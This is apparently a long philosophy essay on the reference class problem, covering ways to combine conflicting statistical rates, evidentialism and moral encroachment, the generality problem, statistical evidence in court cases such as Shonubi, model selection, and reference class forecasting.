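Bacchus and colleagues prove two theorems that recover the sensible parts of the narrowest-class rule. One, the specificity theorem, applies when we have statistics for the class defined by everything we know about a person. If all we know about Anna is that she smokes and runs, and the event happens to 20% of people who do both, then her probability is 20%, whatever the rates in other classes. If we know only that the rate lies in some interval, her probability lies in that interval too, but other information can affect where in the interval it falls.

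The irrelevance theorem covers cases in which we know more about someone than the statistics describe. Suppose 90% of penguins swim, 5% of birds do, and Opus is a black penguin with a large nose. The probability that Opus swims is 90%, even though nobody has counted black penguins with large noses. The theorem requires every other class with statistics to either contain the chosen class or not overlap with it. The class of birds contains penguins, and fish and sparrows don't overlap with them. The condition fails for Anna because the class of smokers overlaps with the class of runners without containing it.

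The method has trouble learning from samples. Even if 90% of the birds in a sample fly, it gives a bird outside the sample a 1/2 probability of flying, because it treats sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated. Anna would have to add the assumption that next year's population will resemble her records. Bacchus and colleagues also describe a variant that does learn from samples, but it generalizes too readily. Given only that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall.

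### Combining the two rates

For overlapping classes, Bacchus and colleagues prove a rule for combining the rates. If two classes have rates a and b, the probability for someone in both is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.05, this gives 0.015/0.68, or about 2.2%, which is lower than both rates.

Thorn reaches the same formula in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* by counting the pairs of one smoker and one runner in which both had the event or neither did. Both had the event in 600 × 50 = 30,000 of these pairs and neither did in 1,400 × 950 = 1,330,000, so both had it in 2.2% of the pairs. Anna paired with herself belongs to this class of pairs, and Thorn argues that the class is more specific than either smokers or runners. Loui had found the same class in Kyburg's system.

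A referee for Thorn's paper pointed out that one could also use triples. With one smoker and two runners who all had the same outcome, the figure falls to about 0.1%. Thorn answers that each class of triples contains a narrower class in which the two runners are the same person, and using that class restores the original 2.2%. But the same problem arises again with larger groups of people, so Thorn has to limit their size. Thorn admits to having no direct argument for a limit, only the indirect one that no direct inference would be justified without it.

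If two classes each have a rate of 80%, the formula gives 94%, which makes sense if they are independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion. But the formula treats 50% as neutral, so the smokers' rate of 30% counts as evidence that Anna won't have the event, even though it is three times the population's rate.

The theorem doesn't apply to Anna's records because it requires that we have no other statistics about the event, and Anna knows that the base rate for everyone is 10%. Without that base rate, the random-worlds method assumes that about half of the people who neither smoke nor run have the event, which is why the formula treats 50% as neutral. The theorem also requires the overlap between the two classes to be a single person or a negligible share of both. Anna's overlap of 20 people is perhaps small enough, at 1% of the smokers and 2% of the runners.

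Pollock proposed a formula that includes the base rate u:

ab(1 − u) / (u(1 − a − b) + ab).

This gives Anna 16.9%. The formula follows if smoking and running are independent among people who had the event, and also among people who didn't. Of the 1,000 people who had the event, 60% smoked and 5% ran, so 30 should have done both. Of the 9,000 who didn't, 15.6% smoked and 10.6% ran, so about 148 should have done both. Of those 178 people, 30 had the event, or 16.9%.

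But the records contain only 20 people who smoke and run, so this independence assumption is false. Pollock's figure could still be right if smoking runners are rarer than expected by the same factor among people with and without the event. Then running would roughly halve the odds of the event for smokers but reduce them by only about 6% for nonsmokers. (The odds are the number of people who have the event divided by the number who don't.) This is possible, but Anna would need some reason to believe it.

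Thorn also objects that Pollock's approach gives far too much confidence about groups that nobody has measured. Pollock considers all the sets of objects that have the same rates as the two classes, and finds that in a very large universe almost all of them have nearly the same rate in their overlap. Anna should then be almost certain that the rate among people who smoke and run is very close to 17%. Pollock also uses the rate among all objects as the base rate. If 1% of all objects have some property and two classes each have a rate of 50%, the formula gives 99% for the overlap, which Thorn finds peculiar. It seems reasonable to me in medicine, where two independent signs that each raise a patient's risk from 1% to 50% would together make the illness almost certain. But the answer depends on which population supplies the base rate. With a base rate of 1% instead of 10%, Anna's figure would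 be 69%, so she would need to choose a reference class for the base rate too.

The records contain more information than either formula uses. Of the 8,000 non-smokers, 400 had the event, which is 5%, the same as the rate among runners. Of the 1,000 runners, 980 don't smoke, which may be the only reason their rate is low. We don't know how many of the 20 runners who smoke had the event, but between 30 and 50 of the 980 non-smoking runners must have had it. That is 3.1% to 5.1%, so running seems to make at most a modest difference to non-smokers.

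The random-worlds method can use all of this information. Bacchus and colleagues show that, for simple attributes like these, it agrees with the principle of maximum entropy, which chooses the distribution that adds the least information to what we already know. The table gives the number of people in the overlap, 20, but not their outcomes. Applied to all the counts in the table, the principle implies that running changes the odds of the event by the same factor for smokers and non-smokers. That factor is about 0.89, and about 5.5 of the 20 people would have the event, so Anna's probability is 28%.

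| Method | What it assumes about people who smoke and run | Anna's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two rates | The rates are independent evidence, and 50% is neutral | 2.2% |
| Product with the 10% base rate | Smoking and running are independent among people with the event and among people without it | 16.9% |
| Plain average | Their rate is halfway between the two rates | 17.5% |
| Random worlds with all the counts | Running changes the odds equally for smokers and non-smokers | 28% |

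The plain average is close to Pollock's figure only by coincidence. It leaves out the base rate and how many runners smoke, and there is no particular reason to weight both classes equally. Weighting them by size would give 21.7%. An average also can't exceed both rates, so it can't represent two risks that add to each other.

If nobody has counted the cases among the 20, I think 28% is the best of these figures, because it uses the most information and its assumption fits what the records show about non-smokers. If someone then finds that 4 of the 20 had the event, that is some evidence for a lower figure, but 28% is well within the 8% to 42% interval.

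### What the statistics leave out

The 28% figure depends on the assumption that running has the same effect on the odds for smokers as for non-smokers, and we can't tell from the table whether it does. A doctor might know whether exercise repairs damage from smoking or can trigger the event in a smoker. She could learn more from a small trial of exercise among smokers than from another 100,000 records of smokers who don't run.

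She could also look for people who resemble her and give the closest matches more weight. This would let her learn from smokers who cycle, or from former smokers who run. But she would have to decide which of these groups resembles her more, and that again depends on how smoking and exercise affect the body.

A purely formal rule's answer also depends on the words we use to describe the possibilities, as it did with Carnap's methods. Splitting the event into mild and severe forms would cut the product rule's answer for Anna from 2.2% to 1.1%. The same split wouldn't change the 28%, because the base rate and other counts already determine how common the event is.

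Bacchus and colleagues cite a proof by Halpern and Koller that essentially any interesting method of reasoning beyond deduction depends on how we represent the problem, even if the method gives intervals instead of single numbers. One response they consider is to accept this and treat the choice of vocabulary as part of what we know. For example, Anna's records have columns for smoking and running because somebody thought these might affect the event.

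## Does following the evidence settle which class to use?

Anna could give up on formal rules and try to believe whatever her evidence supports. This advice reflects evidentialism, which Feldman and Conee (1985) define in *Evidentialism* as the view that an attitude towards a proposition is epistemically justified for a person at a given time if and only if having that attitude fits the evidence the person has then. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspended judgment, and later writers have added credences. "Epistemically" limits the definition to evidence and truth, leaving aside whether the attitude is kind or useful. Feldman and Conee accept that even a vicious belief can be epistemically justified.

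Someone can also have good evidence for a belief but hold it for a bad reason. Feldman and Conee therefore call an attitude well-founded only if the person bases it on evidence that it fits, and has no larger body of evidence that it doesn't fit. The second condition is a version of the rule of total evidence, that people should use everything they know. Comesaña's *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* gives the example of Fred, whose grey hair is good evidence that he is older than nine, unless you also know that he has a condition that can turn hair grey early. If you know about the condition but also know that he goes to college, you again have good reason to believe that he is older than nine, but you can't base that belief on his hair alone.

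Under the rule, Anna can't use the smokers' 30% as if she didn't run, or the runners' 5% as if she didn't smoke. But her total evidence consists of several rates, the sizes of the groups, and whatever she knows about smoking and exercise, rather than a single class with a known rate. She still has to work out which attitude fits all of that.

### A number, a range or no opinion

Suppose nobody has counted the cases among the 20 people who both smoke and run. Anna could have a single credence, such as the 28% that follows if running changes the odds equally for smokers and non-smokers. But 28% looks more precise than her evidence. She can partly answer this objection by pointing out that records on another 50 people who smoke and run might move her credence by several percentage points, while hardly affecting her credence about a randomly chosen smoker. That shows how weak her evidence is,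 but it doesn't explain why she should start at 28% rather than 20%.

She could instead adopt a range, such as the 5% to 30% that Kyburg and Teng's rule gives. A range better reflects what she doesn't know, but it includes the preventive drug's 15% threshold, so she needs another rule to decide whether to take the drug. A cautious person might choose the option with the smaller worst-case expected harm. Suppose the event does 100 units of harm, and the drug always prevents it but has side effects that do 15 units of harm. Without the drug, her expected harm could be as high as 30 units, so the cautious choice is to take it. But this rule recommends the drug whenever the top of the range is above 15%, even if nearly all of the range is below it, so the choice depends more on her caution than on her evidence.

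The third option is to suspend judgment. Feldman and Conee think this is the right attitude to whether the number of ducks in the world is even, because our evidence makes odd and even equally likely. Anna's evidence, however, supports a risk near 28% much better than a risk near 90%, so she would be ignoring information if she had no opinion. She also has to either take the drug or not. Evidentialism doesn't require her to collect more data, since Feldman and Conee's definition concerns the evidence a person already has.

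Feldman and Conee write of "the" attitude that fits a person's evidence, which suggests there is only one. If several credences fit equally well, two people with Anna's records could hold different justified credences and make opposite decisions about the drug.

### The Cosmos Club

Philosophers have argued most about what statistics support when the reference class is a race or a sex. Their main example involves the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington the night before he was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom. Franklin had been the club's first black member, and nearly all of its attendants were black. A white woman presented him with her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He told her that all the attendants were in uniform and that one of them could perhaps help her.

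The philosopher Tamar Gendler argued in 2011 that the woman's assumption may have been rational given the statistics, although it was plainly objectionable. If, for example, there were 33 black men in the building, and 30 were attendants and three were members or guests, then 91% of them were attendants. Gendler concluded that respect for the evidence can conflict with the wish to avoid racism.

Defenders of moral encroachment deny that there is a conflict. They hold that moral factors can affect whether a belief is epistemically justified, so the woman's belief could be unjustified even if the statistics made it probable. As Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, explains, they disagree about how this works:

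- Mark Schroeder thinks that only evidence can justify a belief, but that the amount required rises with the moral cost of being wrong. Falsely taking a black man for staff adds to a long history of similar injuries.
- Rima Basu emphasizes where the statistic comes from. If race is a good guide to who works at the club only because the club was racist, a guest should look for more evidence before relying on it.
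- Sarah Moss thinks people have a moral duty to keep in mind that someone may differ from the typical member of a reference class. On this view, even the belief that Franklin was probably an attendant can be wrong.
- Renée Bolinger objects to accepting the claim, which means taking it for granted in later decisions and no longer considering that it might be false.

In *Social Group Moral Encroachment*, Mitova (2024) applies the idea to groups and argues that dominant groups need more evidence than marginalized ones for some of their beliefs to count as knowledge.

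None of these views would tell Anna which class to use. According to Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, one way for accepting a claim to be justified is that being certain of it wouldn't change which action is best. Suppose Anna is considering whether to accept that she won't have the event. If she were certain of that, she would skip the drug. Skipping it is also best at the runners' rate of 5%, so she would pass the test, but taking it is best at the smokers' rate of 30%, so she would fail. To apply the test, Anna needs a probability, and she has to choose a class to get one.

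Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *Morality Does Not Encroach* that morality cannot significantly affect belief without also affecting credences, and that even a small effect on credences conflicts with basic principles such as coherence. In the club example, with its invented numbers, if a guest knows that 30 of the 33 men are attendants but lowers her credence to 0.5 for each of them, her credences imply an expected total of 16.5 attendants, although she knows there are 30. She could keep a credence of 0.91 for each man and refuse to form an outright belief about any of them, but then morality would not have changed the probability.

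Gardiner objects that moral encroachment can also favour the belief with less evidence. Most people in the world have brown eyes, so it seems fine to believe that a random person probably does. Gardiner notes that brown-eyed people are overrepresented in prisons, so the same belief about a random prisoner has more support. But being in prison is morally significant, which raises the stakes and could make the better-supported belief unjustified.

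Moral stakes may not always make a belief harder to justify. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* describes racial generalizations for which high stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. In *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that moral considerations can push in several directions at once.

### Did the guest use the wrong class?

Gardiner defends evidentialism by arguing that the woman ignored much of her evidence. She should have paid attention to whether Franklin was wearing a uniform or dinner clothes, which was a much better guide than his race. Franklin was also 80, very old for an attendant, and was probably behaving like a host.

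The invented numbers support Gardiner. Although 30 of the 33 black men are attendants, none of the black men in suits is. Even if one attendant had changed out of his uniform to go home, only one of the four black men in suits would be an attendant. Bolinger points out that we can make the statistic as strong as we like by adding more black attendants to the story. But if the extra attendants all wear uniforms, they don't change the probability that a man in a suit is an attendant.

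The same neglect of better information is common in everyday judgments about race and crime. Bolinger (2019) argues in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* that most demographic statistics can't justify treating a stranger as a threat, partly because the people relying on them haven't shown that they are using the right class. Someone free to define classes in any way could put an innocent person in a group with 99 murderers. Rates of attack in ordinary demographic groups are also usually very low. If 1 in 10,000 people would attack a stranger, a group with double that rate still has only 2 attackers in 10,000.

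The Cosmos Club is an easy case, however, because the rule about uniforms had no exceptions. If no man in a suit is an attendant, then no black man in a suit is an attendant, whatever the rate among black men. The rate in one class determines the rate in its overlap with another only when it is 0 or 100%. Neither of Anna's classes has such a rate, so neither can settle her case this way.

Gardiner also considers a case in which the demographic class may be the best one available. A consultant sees a woman's name on a firm's staff list and knows that almost every woman there is an administrative assistant, but can't see her clothes or her office. If 90 of the firm's 100 women are assistants, a credence of about 0.9 that she is one seems to fit the evidence. In a similar case from Goodsell and Hawthorne, Victor wants to impress managers and overhears two women outside an office. He relaxes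 because he knows that very few of the firm's many women are in management, but these two are managers.

The reply about uniforms doesn't work here. Gardiner says instead that the consultant's belief should be tentative and easy to give up. That seems right, and it explains why it would be wrong to keep treating the woman as an assistant after she mentioned her laboratory. It also lets the evidentialist accept the statistic without excusing everything someone might do because of it. Goodsell and Hawthorne point out that the woman at the Cosmos Club would have been rude even if Franklin had been an attendant. They imagine a similar club where the vast majority of people from one marginalized ethnic group are staff, not members. A visiting union organizer from the same group mistakes one of these members for an employee and introduces herself, hoping to help the staff unionize. She relies on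 the same kind of statistic, but it is far from clear that she wrongs him.

Those who agree with Moss would still object to the consultant's credence, or at least to the belief that the woman is probably an assistant. But if two consultants had to bet against each other on the job of every woman on the list, the one who ignored the 90% would lose money to the one who used it.

The staff list is simple because it gives the consultant only one useful statistic. Suppose it also says that the woman works in the laboratory, where 10% of the staff are assistants. She now belongs to one class with a rate of 90% and another with a rate of 10%, and the consultant has the same problem as Anna. Gardiner mentions the philosopher Jessie Munton's suggestion that people can find the right class by asking what explains a statistic. If the firm has so many female assistants because it recruits women mainly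 for its front office, the 90% rate is a poor guide to women in the laboratory. But the consultant needs to know about the firm's hiring to use this suggestion, just as Anna needs to know how running affects smokers.

### The generality problem

Another approach to justification is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman, who also defended evidentialism, argue that reliabilists still have to choose a class for every process, even though their theory might seem to avoid the question of what evidence supports.

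Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that there is a maple near the house is clearly justified. The process that produced it is an instance of forming a belief by sight, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types have very different success rates. Taken alone, the process produced one true belief, so its success rate is 100%, but a lucky guess would have the same rate. The generality problem is to say which type must be reliable for the belief to be justified.

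Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution:

1. It must choose types by a general principle, not case by case to match our intuitions.
2. The chosen types must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified.
3. The principle must stay true to reliabilism, without bringing in some other standard of justification.

Conee and Feldman argue that the obvious proposals fail. Everyday categories are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't pick out a single type, because the same process can be electrochemical, perceptual and visual at once. A reliabilist could divide processes that are based on adequate evidence from processes that aren't, but they regard this as evidentialism under another name. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

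Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that if the problem has no solution, it defeats every plausible theory of justification, including evidentialism. Bishop imagines a doctor, Sandra, judging whether a heart attack patient, Sam, is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a simple decision tree that she knows is more reliable than doctors. It classes patients as high risk if their lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or below, or if they are over 62.5 years old and have sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), and as low risk otherwise. The tree classes Sam as low risk, and Sandra seems justified in believing this because she knows the method is reliable. But her reasoning also belongs to countless other types of reasoning, so any theory that accepts this justification has to explain why the tree's record is the relevant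 one.

Paula, another of Bishop's characters, shows why an explanation is necessary. She does several thousand simple sums between noon and 4:55, then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by saying that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five were true. This "process" has a better record than Sandra's tree, but it doesn't justify her optimism. Counting only the process a person chose to rely on doesn't help either, because Paula could have chosen hers.

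Bishop responds to the possible objection that Sandra's belief rests only on Sam's age, blood pressure and heartbeat, not on the tree's record, by arguing that she may need the tree to see what those facts imply. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about American presidents can be justified in believing that Lincoln was the 16th if a historian they know to be reliable says so.

Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, replies that an evidentialist can explain the justification in Bishop's examples without facing a similar problem. For Paula, the rule of total evidence seems to be enough. She knows that she formed her last few beliefs by daydreaming, and a record consisting almost entirely of sums is no evidence that her daydreams are accurate. Sandra has no comparable reason to set the tree's record aside. But suppose she learns that Sam has a rare blood disorder, and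 that only a handful of the patients used to test the tree had it. She then has to weigh a good record among heart attack patients in general against a few cases that resemble Sam more closely. The rule requires her to take both into account but doesn't specify how much each should count. Tolly (2017), in *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, defends Bishop's argument against its critics.

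### What makes a credence fit?

Comesaña has tried to solve the generality problem by building evidence into reliabilism. On this proposal, the relevant type of process is believing a proposition p on the basis of evidence E. In the version that uses probabilities, a belief is justified if the person bases it on E,

Pr(p|E) ≥ r,

and no larger body of evidence that the person has brings the probability below r. Here r is the threshold for justified belief. One can treat credences similarly by requiring a person's credence in p to equal Pr(p|E), where E is their total evidence.

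In *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, Matheson (2015) argues that Comesaña's original proposal fails and that evidentialism has no parallel problem. One difficulty for the proposal is that some beliefs, such as belief in the law of gravitation, are always true, so holding them because of a dream would be a perfectly reliable process.

For Anna, the important question is what Pr means. If it is a frequency, she has to find how often the event happens among people who have her evidence, and she may be the only one. Comesaña also argues that frequencies can't make credences rational by themselves. Suppose that 40% of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. Someone who knows nothing about oaks might see such a leaf and have a credence of 0.4 that it came from an oak, but the match with the frequency would be luck. For that credence to be rational, the person would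 first need to learn the frequency, which already requires justified beliefs.

Comesaña therefore takes Pr to be an evidential probability, the credence that is rational given the evidence. This avoids the problem with the leaf, but it is close to circular as an explanation of justified credence. Comesaña concedes that the theory can't explain justification in terms that don't presuppose it, which reliabilism was supposed to do. Carnap tried to define evidential probabilities by logic alone and failed. Comesaña thinks they exist anyway, because the alternative is to allow any coherent response to the evidence.

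Evidentialists face the same difficulty with the word "fits". They escape the generality problem as Conee and Feldman first stated it, because their definition doesn't require measuring a process's reliability. But they still need to explain why one credence fits a set of conflicting rates better than another. Feldman and Conee didn't offer their definition as a full analysis of justification, so they can't be faulted for leaving out a formula. Without one, though, the reference class problem remains unsolved, as a question about which credence fits the evidence.

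The rule of total evidence still excludes the Cosmos Club guest's belief and Paula's optimism, because both depend on ignoring something the person knows. It doesn't exclude either credence when two people study all of Anna's records and settle on 17% and 28%. They disagree about how smoking and running combine, and evidentialism doesn't determine which credence fits without a further account of what the records support.

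## How do courts and forecasters choose a class?

A court has to reach a verdict even when people disagree about what the records support. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published what is now a standard example of statistical evidence in law. In Bolinger's retelling, 500 people are in the stands at an event, but only 25 paid. The organizers took cash and gave out no tickets, so nobody can check who paid. Since 475 of the 500 didn't pay, the probability that a spectator called Alfred didn't pay is 95%. A civil court normally needs only to find a claim more probable than not, yet it seems wrong to rule against him. On the same evidence, the organizers could win against all 500 spectators, including the 25 who paid.

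Most of the debate about this case is over whether a bare statistic can justify a verdict at all, which overlaps with the debate about moral encroachment. The published version of the same paper adds other classes the court could use. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if the court goes by the whole crowd, 10% by the Scouts and 33% by the Canadians.

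If Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there, however, we can deduce from the counts that he paid, even though 99% of the crowd didn't. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only 10 people paid. At least one payer must therefore be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both.

If 20 people paid, the counts no longer settle whether Alfred did. If he paid, so did eight of the other nine Scouts, one of the other two Canadians and ten of the remaining 988 spectators. If he didn't, all the other Scouts and Canadians paid, along with nine of the rest. The random-worlds method, which gives equal weight to every set of payers that fits the counts, makes it about 1,760 times as likely that he paid as that he didn't. That estimate would be badly wrong if the other Scouts paid only because a troop leader bought their places, and Alfred came alone.

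### Charles Shonubi's eight trips

The problem came up in an American drug case. On December 10, 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York stopped Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who worked as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. Over two days he passed 103 balloons of heroin. A chemist picked four of them at random, weighed the heroin inside and multiplied to get an estimated total of 427.4 grams.

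A jury convicted Shonubi of importing that heroin. His passport and work records indicated that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, his punishment depended on the total amount he had carried, including heroin he was never charged with importing.

The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first assumed that Shonubi had carried the same amount on all eight trips and multiplied 427.4 grams by eight. The total of 3,419 grams raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Weinstein imposed 151 months. In 1993 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated the sentence because it wanted "specific evidence" of what Shonubi had carried on the earlier trips.

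In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1995) tried again with statistics about other people. The government's expert, David Boyum, obtained records of 117 Nigerians whom officers had caught at the same airport with swallowed heroin between Shonubi's first and last trips. Their loads ranged from 42 to 1,225 grams and averaged 432. Boyum had a computer pick seven of these loads at random, add them up and repeat the process 100,000 times. The total exceeded 2,090 grams in 99% of the runs.

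The defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein, accepted the calculation but disputed that it applied to Shonubi. The data showed how much loads varied between smugglers but not how one smuggler's load changed from trip to trip, and beginners may carry less. The defence also argued that officers are more likely to catch people with large loads, so the 117 probably carried more than smugglers usually do.

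Weinstein also appointed two experts of his own, David Schum and Peter Tillers. Schum spent three hours filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar and decided that hardly anyone could swallow so many on a first attempt. He and Tillers therefore imagined Shonubi starting with 42 grams, the lightest load in the data, and working up to 427 on the eighth trip. Equal increases give a total of about 1,900 grams, and they calculated 1,479 grams for a slower learner. Both totals are above 1,000 grams, the threshold for the offence level the government wanted. Shonubi would have reached that threshold by averaging only 82 grams on the seven earlier trips.

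Weinstein found that the total was between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. He added an increase for lying under oath, as the appeals court had ordered, and again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

The appeals court rejected this sentence too. Chief Judge Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, wrote that the records of the 117 smugglers arguably provided some basis for an estimate but were evidence of what other people had done. The guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as conduct proved at trial, so the court required evidence about Shonubi himself, such as his own drug records or admissions. It ordered a sentence based on 427.4 grams and the increase for perjury. In a further opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*, the district court put the bottom of the new range at 97 months.

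Newman also had to explain why the court had accepted an estimate based on four balloons. One reason was that Shonubi hadn't objected to it. The estimate also concerned the crime of which the jury had convicted him, and it came from his own balloons. Finkelstein gave a statistical reason that seems stronger. The chemist chose the four balloons at random from the 103, whereas the 117 smugglers weren't a random sample from all smuggling trips.

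Shonubi's last load and the average of the 117 loads differ by only 5 grams, so the court didn't have to choose between conflicting figures. But both figures come entirely from trips that ended in arrest, unlike his first seven. Simulations using the same 117 loads couldn't correct for this difference.

The requirement of specific evidence still applies. In *United States v. Pauling* (2019), the Second Circuit applied it to a jury's finding about drug quantity, but also allowed evidence from which a jury could logically extrapolate the amount.

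### Toll collectors and buses

In 2001 Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked why the court should compare Shonubi with Nigerian smugglers at one airport when he belonged to many other classes. For example, he was a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors presumably import almost no heroin.

Toll collectors are a poor comparison, because a court that used them would have to ignore the 103 balloons. But the court could account for the balloons and still choose among many classes, such as smugglers of all nationalities, smugglers who changed planes in Amsterdam, or smugglers with regular jobs. Boyum's 99% reflects only how much random draws from the 117 loads vary, not the uncertainty about which class to use.

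In 2007, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued, more sceptically, that mathematical models can't measure the strength of evidence in a particular case, because the number depends on the class and the mathematics doesn't determine which class to use. In another standard example, which Bolinger traces to a 1940s lawsuit, an unidentified bus injures Jones in a town where the Blue Bus Company operates 90% of the buses. The company might operate only 20% of the buses on the street where the accident happened, but 60% of those that run there at night. If the accident happened at night, buses on that street at night look like the best class, unless the 60% comes from only a handful of journeys.

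Allen and Pardo preferred to describe trials as contests between explanations, with the court asking which side's story better explains all the evidence. This is probably closer to how jurors think. It also lets them use facts without statistics, such as a driver's unexplained dent. But jurors who find the figure for the street more informative than the figure for the town have still chosen a class, and the theory has no rule for that choice.

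### Letting a formula choose between the parties' classes

In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) observes that statistics can matter in court for questions as different as the rarity of a DNA profile, the value of damaged property and the chance that a defendant will reoffend. If no principle favours one class over another, each side can pick the class that suits it. Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009) proposes treating the choice of class as a choice between statistical models, which statisticians already have methods for making. In an adversarial trial, the judge only has to decide which of the parties' proposed classes does better, not find the best of all possible classes.

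A common method is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of rates that a model estimates from the data, L is the probability of the observed records under the model with its best-fitting rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower scores are better. Since dividing a class never worsens the fit, a criterion based on fit alone would keep dividing until everyone was in a class of one. AIC therefore adds 2 points to the score for each rate. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that this is roughly how much better, on average, a model scores on the data used to estimate its rates than on new data from the same source.

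Suppose Anna and an insurer go to court over her premium, using the invented records in which 4 of the 20 people who both smoke and run had the event. The insurer wants to classify people by smoking, and Anna by running. Someone else suggests a separate rate for people who do both.

| Classes | Rates estimated (k) | −2 ln L | AIC | Anna's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1 | 6,501.7 | 6,503.7 | 10% |
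| Runners, non-runners | 2 | 6,465.2 | 6,469.2 | 5% |
| Smokers, non-smokers | 2 | 5,619.7 | 5,623.7 | 30% |
| Smokers who run, other smokers, non-smokers | 3 | 5,618.7 | 5,624.7 | 20% |

The insurer's grouping by smoking scores more than 800 points better on AIC than Anna's grouping by running, because smoking predicts the event far better. Giving smokers who run their own rate improves the fit by 1 point but adds a penalty of 2, so they stay grouped with the other smokers and Anna's risk is put at 30%. Salmon's test for a homogeneous class favoured the same grouping, but it required judging whether the evidence for a difference was strong enough. AIC has a fixed cut-off, and both sides can check the arithmetic.

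As with Kyburg and Teng's rules, one person's outcome can change the answer sharply. If 3 of the 20 had the event and the total for smokers stayed the same, the separate rate would improve the fit by about 2.5 points. The criterion would then divide the smokers, and Anna's figure would fall from 30% to 15%. Cheng's idea doesn't require a court to discard the losing model, but a court that averaged the models would need a rule for weighting them.

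The parties could also argue about which criterion to use. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty of ln n points for each rate, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records the penalty is 9.2 points, so BIC requires stronger evidence than AIC to divide a class. If only 2 of the 20 had the event, Anna's estimated risk would be 10% under AIC and 30% under BIC, on opposite sides of the 15% threshold for her preventive drug. Statisticians usually recommend AIC for prediction and BIC for finding the true model among the candidates. This is a reason to prefer AIC here, though not a decisive one when the sample is so small.

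A more serious objection is that a party can search for a favourable class before the trial. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* is a general critique of such model selection criteria, not a reply to Cheng. It argues that their penalty for complexity can't correct overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) when people design models after seeing the data, or consider too many models without a positive reason for each.

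This could happen in court. In a large sample, an attribute that makes no difference to the rate still has about a 16% chance of improving the fit by more than 2 points. An expert who tries 20 such attributes, unrelated to each other, has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that passes. If the expert shows the court only that one, the formula's penalty covers one extra rate but not the other 19 attempts. A court could reduce the problem by making each side name its classes before seeing the outcomes, or disclose everything it tried.

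Franklin (2010) replied to Cheng in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* with an example from artificial intelligence research. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Feature selection keeps the attributes that help to predict an outcome and discards the rest. It would rightly discard Nixon's shoe size, but his religion and his party both seem relevant, and there may be as few Quaker Republicans to count as there are smokers who run.

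Model selection would not have fixed the estimate in Shonubi's case either. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new cases from the same source as the old ones. A court could have used it to test whether age or sex helped to predict the loads of the 117 smugglers, since the government had those details. But the court couldn't have tested the effect of experience, because the records didn't show how many trips each smuggler had made. Nor could it have compared the smugglers who were caught with those who got through. Even a perfect estimate would not have settled whether a judge should lengthen someone's sentence because of what other people did.

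### The outside view

Forecasters often have more freedom than courts to use statistics about other cases, and many begin with them. In the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project tend to focus on its details and underestimate its cost and duration. Looking only at the details is now called the inside view. Kahneman and Tversky recommended also looking at how similar projects had turned out, which is called the outside view.

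Reference class forecasting turns this advice into a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar projects that people have already finished.
2. Find the distribution of the outcome in that class, such as how far costs exceeded the original estimates.
3. Use that distribution to forecast the new project's outcome.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, and the consultancy COWI adapted the method for the British Department for Transport in 2004. One of its first uses was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The existing forecast was £320 million, which included £256 million for the work and a 25% allowance for overruns. Engineers at Arup used the department's guidelines to calculate that an 80% chance of staying within budget would require a 57% allowance, for a total of £400 million.

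They warned that even this was probably too low. The guidelines covered the right kind of project, but only once it had reached the decision to build. The tram was at an earlier, riskier stage, so the class understated its risk. When trams began running in 2014, three years late, the cost had reached £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. This suggests that the original 25% allowance was far too small. The 80% figure could still have been right, because one project in five should exceed such a budget.

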